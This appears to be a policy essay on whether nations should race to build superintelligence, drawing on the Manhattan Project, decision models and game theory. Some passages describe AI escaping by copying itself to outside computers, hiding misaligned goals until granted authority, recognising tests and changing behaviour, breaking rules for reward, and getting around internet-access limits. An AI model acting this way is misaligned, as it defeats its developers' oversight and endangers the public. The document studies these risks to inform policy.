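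The most convincing evidence that a rival is racing would be chips, people and money all moving to a single project, because if the rival were not racing, the ordinary explanations for each shift would all have to be true at once. A single sign, such as one company no longer releasing its models openly, should change an estimate very little.

Outsiders can track a rival's chips and power supplies more easily than its AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count these capabilities as one counts planes or missiles, and that assessments are often wrong. Christian Ruhl, in his exchange with Belfield, suggested that claims of superiority may be harder to verify for software. Tracking chips and power may become less informative if better algorithms let developers build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

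Officials should decide in advance which observations would raise their estimate of the chance that a rival is racing and which would lower it. If the rival's researchers keep publishing, chips keep going to many companies, and spending follows commercial demand, officials should think a state sprint less likely, even though they can't rule out a hidden one.

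## Acting first when the winner may lose control of what it builds

Outsiders cannot rule out a hidden race to superintelligence. If a hostile rival is in one, a government's rationale for racing looks stronger than it did for the atomic bomb. But superintelligence might also destroy the people who build it along with everyone else, a danger the Manhattan Project's physicists had to consider when they asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

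### The case for acting first

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders, and they eventually die. A regime whose AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and informers would not need anyone's loyalty, and the systems could go on serving it after its founder's death. Waiting may therefore be as irreversible as acting. People who urge caution often treat waiting as the safe choice because they can change their minds later, but a country that waited and lost to such a regime could not.

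In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the argument for racing, which they say rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it would give a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is racing or probably will. Frisch and Peierls relied on much the same premises in 1940.

Advocates of racing make three further arguments. AGI that does what people want could cure diseases and make the world much richer, so it is better to have it sooner. Researchers may not be able to learn how to control very capable systems until they have such systems to study or to help them. And AI may speed up AI research so much that each generation quickly builds a better one. This process, called an intelligence explosion, could turn a small lead into a huge one.

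The United States could not use its atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, but superintelligence might give its owner that kind of power. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a defence that no missile could penetrate. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as wanting a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". If someone is going to have such superiority, it is reasonable to prefer that it be a democracy.

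### A weapon that obeys and a system that may not

The main danger of atomic bombs came from the people who controlled them, because a bomb did nothing until somebody ordered an attack. Truman could therefore keep the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and decide later whether to use them.

A superintelligence could be dangerous as soon as it existed. It might escape during training or testing, for instance by copying itself to computers its developers do not control. It might also behave well until a government gave it authority over weapons or factories, and then act in ways nobody intended. Developers shape an AI system's goals only indirectly, by rewarding behaviour they like, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training.

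Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. They also say that AI systems already knowingly break rules to obtain reward, citing investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A superintelligence could harm people without hating them. Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose nest lies in the path of a hydroelectric project.

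A government that withheld that authority would give up much of the military value of superintelligence, which would come from letting it act, whereas a bomb can deter an enemy while in storage. In a crisis, the government might also fear that humans would decide too slowly. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and think weaker states that are losing ground may find automation especially attractive.

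The race rationale assumes that superintelligence could defeat any army. Katzke and Futerman argue that this assumption also counts against racing, because an uncontrolled superintelligence could defeat the army of the country that built it. They add that loss of control is more likely if the assumption holds. The winner would gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very quickly, because otherwise rivals could catch up or interfere. That speed would leave little time to develop and test ways of controlling the AI.

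A post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet compares racing to build something the winner may not control to several cities racing to pull wooden horses through their gates, without knowing which contain treasure and which contain enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are pulling hard is a poor reason for a city to bring in the biggest horse. The comparison is partly fair, but an advocate of racing could answer that the soldiers in a neighbour's horse might attack every city.

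### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to discuss the bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the explosion could heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar worry. Hans Bethe soon found strong reasons to think this could not happen, but Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan.

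Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he wrote that he and Oppenheimer agreed that nobody must ever build a bomb unless the theorists firmly concluded that it could not ignite the air or the sea. This stopping rule would have applied however close Germany was to a bomb, and nobody set a similar rule for the German threat.

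The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and published a more precise version in a magazine article in 1959. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives, not counting future generations.

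There are good reasons to doubt the figure. In his memoir, published only three years earlier, Compton called for a firm conclusion and gave no acceptable probability. The theorists were comparing the energy fusion would release with the energy the air would lose, which does not produce odds. When Buck's story attracted attention again in the 1970s, Bethe replied that ignition had been impossible. Compton had died in 1962 and could not explain what he had meant. Buck may have misunderstood him, or Compton may have been putting a number on his remaining doubt about the calculation.

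Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the physics in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually known as LA-602. Even after deliberately exaggerating how readily nitrogen nuclei would react, they found that the air would always radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor. They finished the report a year after the first test, though physicists had studied the question well before the test.

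The risk of losing control of superintelligence is much harder to estimate. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner of a race builds it with ordinary precautions, which is 50,000 times Buck's figure. They base this on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. These are opinions about a technology nobody has built, and the true risk could be far lower or far higher. AI researchers have no theory for calculating it, whereas the physicists could work from known laws about nuclei and radiation.

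Officials may also accept much more risk than Compton would. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that fear of losing to a rival could lead governments to tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control". The three compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Compton took the opposite view, that even Nazi rule would be better than death.

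### Adding loss of control to the decision model

The earlier decision model favours building when *p* × *e* × *H* is greater than *C*. Let *q* now stand for the chance of losing control of one's own system, and *L* for the harm that would follow. Building is then worthwhile if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C* + *q* × *L*.

As before, let *H*, the harm if only the rival has the technology, be 100 and *C*, the other costs of building, be 3. Let *L*, the harm from losing control, be 200, twice *H*. A careful programme averts half the harm from the rival (*e* = 0.5) and has a 2 per cent chance of losing control. A hasty programme is more likely to win, so it averts 80 per cent of that harm, but it skips tests and has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. The table shows the expected gain or loss compared with not building.

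| Chance that the rival succeeds (*p*) | Careful programme | Hasty programme | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2 | −25 | Do not build |
| 30% | +8 | −9 | Build carefully |
| 50% | +18 | +7 | Build carefully |
| 100% | +43 | +47 | Build hastily |

If the rival has a 30 per cent chance of success, it is a serious danger and a careful programme is worthwhile, but a hasty one is worse than not building at all. Haste becomes the best choice only when the rival's chance is above about 87 per cent. If *L* is raised to 1,000 to count the future generations that extinction would prevent from living, haste is not justified even when the rival is certain to succeed, because the hasty programme loses 73 while the careful one still gains 27.

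The best reply from an advocate of racing is that the rival may lose control too, and its runaway system would endanger everyone. Suppose the rival is in such a hurry that it has a 30 per cent chance of losing control. With *L* back at 200, the average harm if the rival finishes first rises from 100 to 130, and haste becomes the best choice at about 67 per cent instead of 87. But winning prevents the rival's accident only if the winner can then stop the rival from building its own system, which the United States could not do with the bomb.

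Katzke and Futerman give a simpler example in which an endangered state would gamble. In their example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build one. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. A government that cares only about national survival would then build, since 10 is less than 20. The United States would hold back if haste raised the risk of losing control above 20 per cent, or if China would keep control of its system and the American government considered extinction from loss of control more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance.

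These calculations treat the rival's chance of success as fixed. If an American sprint made China more likely to start one of its own, racing would look even worse.

### What the winner would actually gain

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: the United States might lose it, it might lead to war, and people might lose control of AI altogether. All three make a race less attractive even to a country that starts ahead.

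A leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but gain little over one at level 29. Rivals can also catch up by theft, and one that stole a finished system would save much of the cost of developing it. People generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where level 5 would stop the most determined operations by powerful states. An intelligence explosion could open up a larger gap, but it would also make it more likely that no government controlled the result.

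If the leader made its systems secure enough to prevent theft, a rival might attack its data centres or chip factories instead. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival would hold back only if it did not understand what superintelligence could do, did not know how close the leader was to building it, or thought it could win the race itself. In the last case, the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

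Rendall and colleagues doubt that war would follow so readily. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over computers that appear harmless. They think war would become more likely if a rival could see an intelligence explosion under way. An advocate of racing can reasonably answer that Katzke and Futerman expect governments to be more rational and better informed than they usually are. But a rival that failed to recognize the importance of superintelligence would also be less likely to race, which weakens the reason for hurrying.

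Doubts about a decisive advantage have a similar effect. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, the winner of the race would gain less power and losing would be less terrible. A country that could still deter the winner would have time to catch up, so it should be less willing to risk losing control to come first.

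A successful American project could also endanger democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people who controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign governments, which would make a coup easier. They agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia. But a race would favour speed and secrecy, making it harder for Congress, courts and the public to keep control. Defenders of racing can reply that a democracy at least begins with such institutions. Whether that advantage lasts would depend on what the government does before it builds the system.

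### Whether speed helps safety research

Advocates of racing argue that slowing AI development would slow safety research too, since researchers need advanced systems to study. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human and use it to work out how to control more powerful AI. The argument has some merit, because methods that work on a weak system may fail on a stronger one.

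But researchers also need time with each system before a stronger one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a race that doubles the speed of development, which leaves researchers half as long to learn from AI at each level of capability. More researchers could make up for some of the lost time, but competition encourages companies to assign people and computers to making their systems more capable.

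Much safety research also depends on developers being able to stop. Researchers test whether a system can deceive people or help make weapons, and whether its goals differ from those its developers intended. A bad result is useful only if the developer is willing to delay or abandon the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this point from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who calls the ability to hold back "capability restraint". A race weakens this restraint, so the tests become less useful as systems become more dangerous.

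Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead for safety also depends on a government that would choose to do so. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She thinks much of the danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when governments may misjudge each other, so getting through it faster could make relations more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that rapid development is already leading developers to cut corners, and warns of catastrophic accidents, misuse or war. Kreps's argument is strongest if the arrival of AGI would settle who is ahead and what the technology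 can do. If it began an intelligence explosion instead, governments would face even greater uncertainty with less time to respond.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project can itself encourage haste. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), Friederich and Dung criticise the common proposal to "solve the alignment problem", that is, to find a way to make AI act as people intend. They argue that people often treat alignment as a single, well-defined technical problem that scientists can realistically solve, and as a property that an AI either has or lacks. Any of these assumptions may be wrong, and together they may make faster development seem more responsible than it is.

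The physicists at Los Alamos had a clear goal, and the test of July 1945 showed that they had reached it. No single test could show that a superintelligence would remain safe, especially if it could recognise the test. Even a perfectly obedient one could serve a dictator. Still, a large scientific effort could reduce the danger without solving every part of the problem. In 2023 the writer Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. Such a project would avoid much of Friederich and Dung's criticism if it funded research without setting a deadline for building superintelligence.

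### Whether rivals could hold back together

Many advocates of racing accept that everyone would be safer if nobody raced, but think that each country would still do better by racing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

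In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. They therefore believe an agreement could survive imperfect inspections. But the low threshold depends on treating defeat as only slightly worse than both racing. If the loser gets −10, because it would live under permanent foreign rule, the threshold rises to about 58 per cent. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's fear would therefore need much stronger evidence before trusting a rival.

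Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends on a similar judgement. They start with payoffs that make racing the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower the payoff from a mutual race because of its dangers. They also lower the payoff from racing alone, to no more than that of mutual restraint, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. If racing alone were worth even slightly more than mutual restraint, racing would again be the better choice whatever the rival did. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they consider that situation unrealistic.

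Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, identify when each side of this dispute is right. Let *G* be the difference in value between coming first and coming second, *x* the chance that a careful country beats a hasty one, and *c* the extra danger to both countries when either one hurries. Two equal rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma if

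(0.5 − *x*) × *G* > *c*.

If coming first is worth 100 more than coming second and a careful country would still win 30 per cent of the time, the expected gain from racing is 20. Each country then races if the expected harm from the shared danger is below 20, but can safely hold back with its rival if the harm is greater. Fear of losing control can therefore make cooperation possible, provided both governments share it.

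In this model, a country should always race against a rival that is already racing, because the full danger exists as soon as one of them races. Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because they assume the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a country that holds back might still win, and would then win safely.

They compare racing with pausing to make the technology safe. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing control does harm *C*, which excludes the cost of building the technology. A safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if the loser also benefits. Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable countries.

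| Situation | A country pauses if its rival does when *C* is above | It pauses even if its rival races when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything; little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The winner takes everything; more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser shares some of the benefits; little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first situation, two governments could hold back together if each thought losing control was at least 1.6 times as bad as winning was good. Either would stop alone only if it thought losing control was almost nine times as bad. Many people would say extinction is much worse than that, but a ruler who mainly fears losing power may not. If one country is ahead, it may want to pause, but the other may use the pause to catch up.

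The model's assumptions favour pausing, because a country that pauses and later wins has no chance of losing control. If a pause only reduced the risk from 15 per cent to 10, both governments would have less reason to agree to one. Roussel and colleagues quote a more practical objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a strong argument against stopping alone in most of their cases, but a weaker one against a pause that both countries could verify.

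Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about loss of control. They point out that 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and that several then set up AI safety institutes. The evidence is mixed, since the Trump administration has put more emphasis on winning the race. A government that sets up an institute to study a danger may still be unwilling to give up an advantage to avoid that danger.

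Verification would be easier if superintelligence required enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell such projects from most civilian AI, though better algorithms might eventually let developers use less conspicuous equipment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for countries to deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. This might delay a race, but a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war.

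Rivals could reduce some of the danger without an agreement. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest doing the same with methods of controlling AI, since no country wants its rival to lose control. Publishing some methods could also help the rival build more useful systems, so governments would have to choose carefully what to share.

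### Whether a competitor can afford to stop

Part of the argument for racing assumes that a competitor cannot risk stopping. Suppose a leading AI company stopped training its most capable models for two weeks because one of them had got around the limits on its internet access.

Such a pause would be evidence that a company with active competitors can give up some time for safety. The incident that prompted it would also make it harder to assume that *q* is close to zero, because containment would have failed before the company released the model or deliberately gave it any authority.

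But two weeks is a small part of a lead that lasts several months. The company might still refuse to pause for a year, or to pause at all if a rival were about to overtake it. It would also have acted only after something had gone wrong. With superintelligence, the first serious failure might leave nobody able to order a pause, so developers would have to be willing to stop in response to a warning alone.

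A company can pause by itself and resume when it is satisfied with its own precautions. Stopping together would be harder for governments. The United States and China would each need to know that the other had really stopped, and they would have to agree on the conditions under which either could resume.
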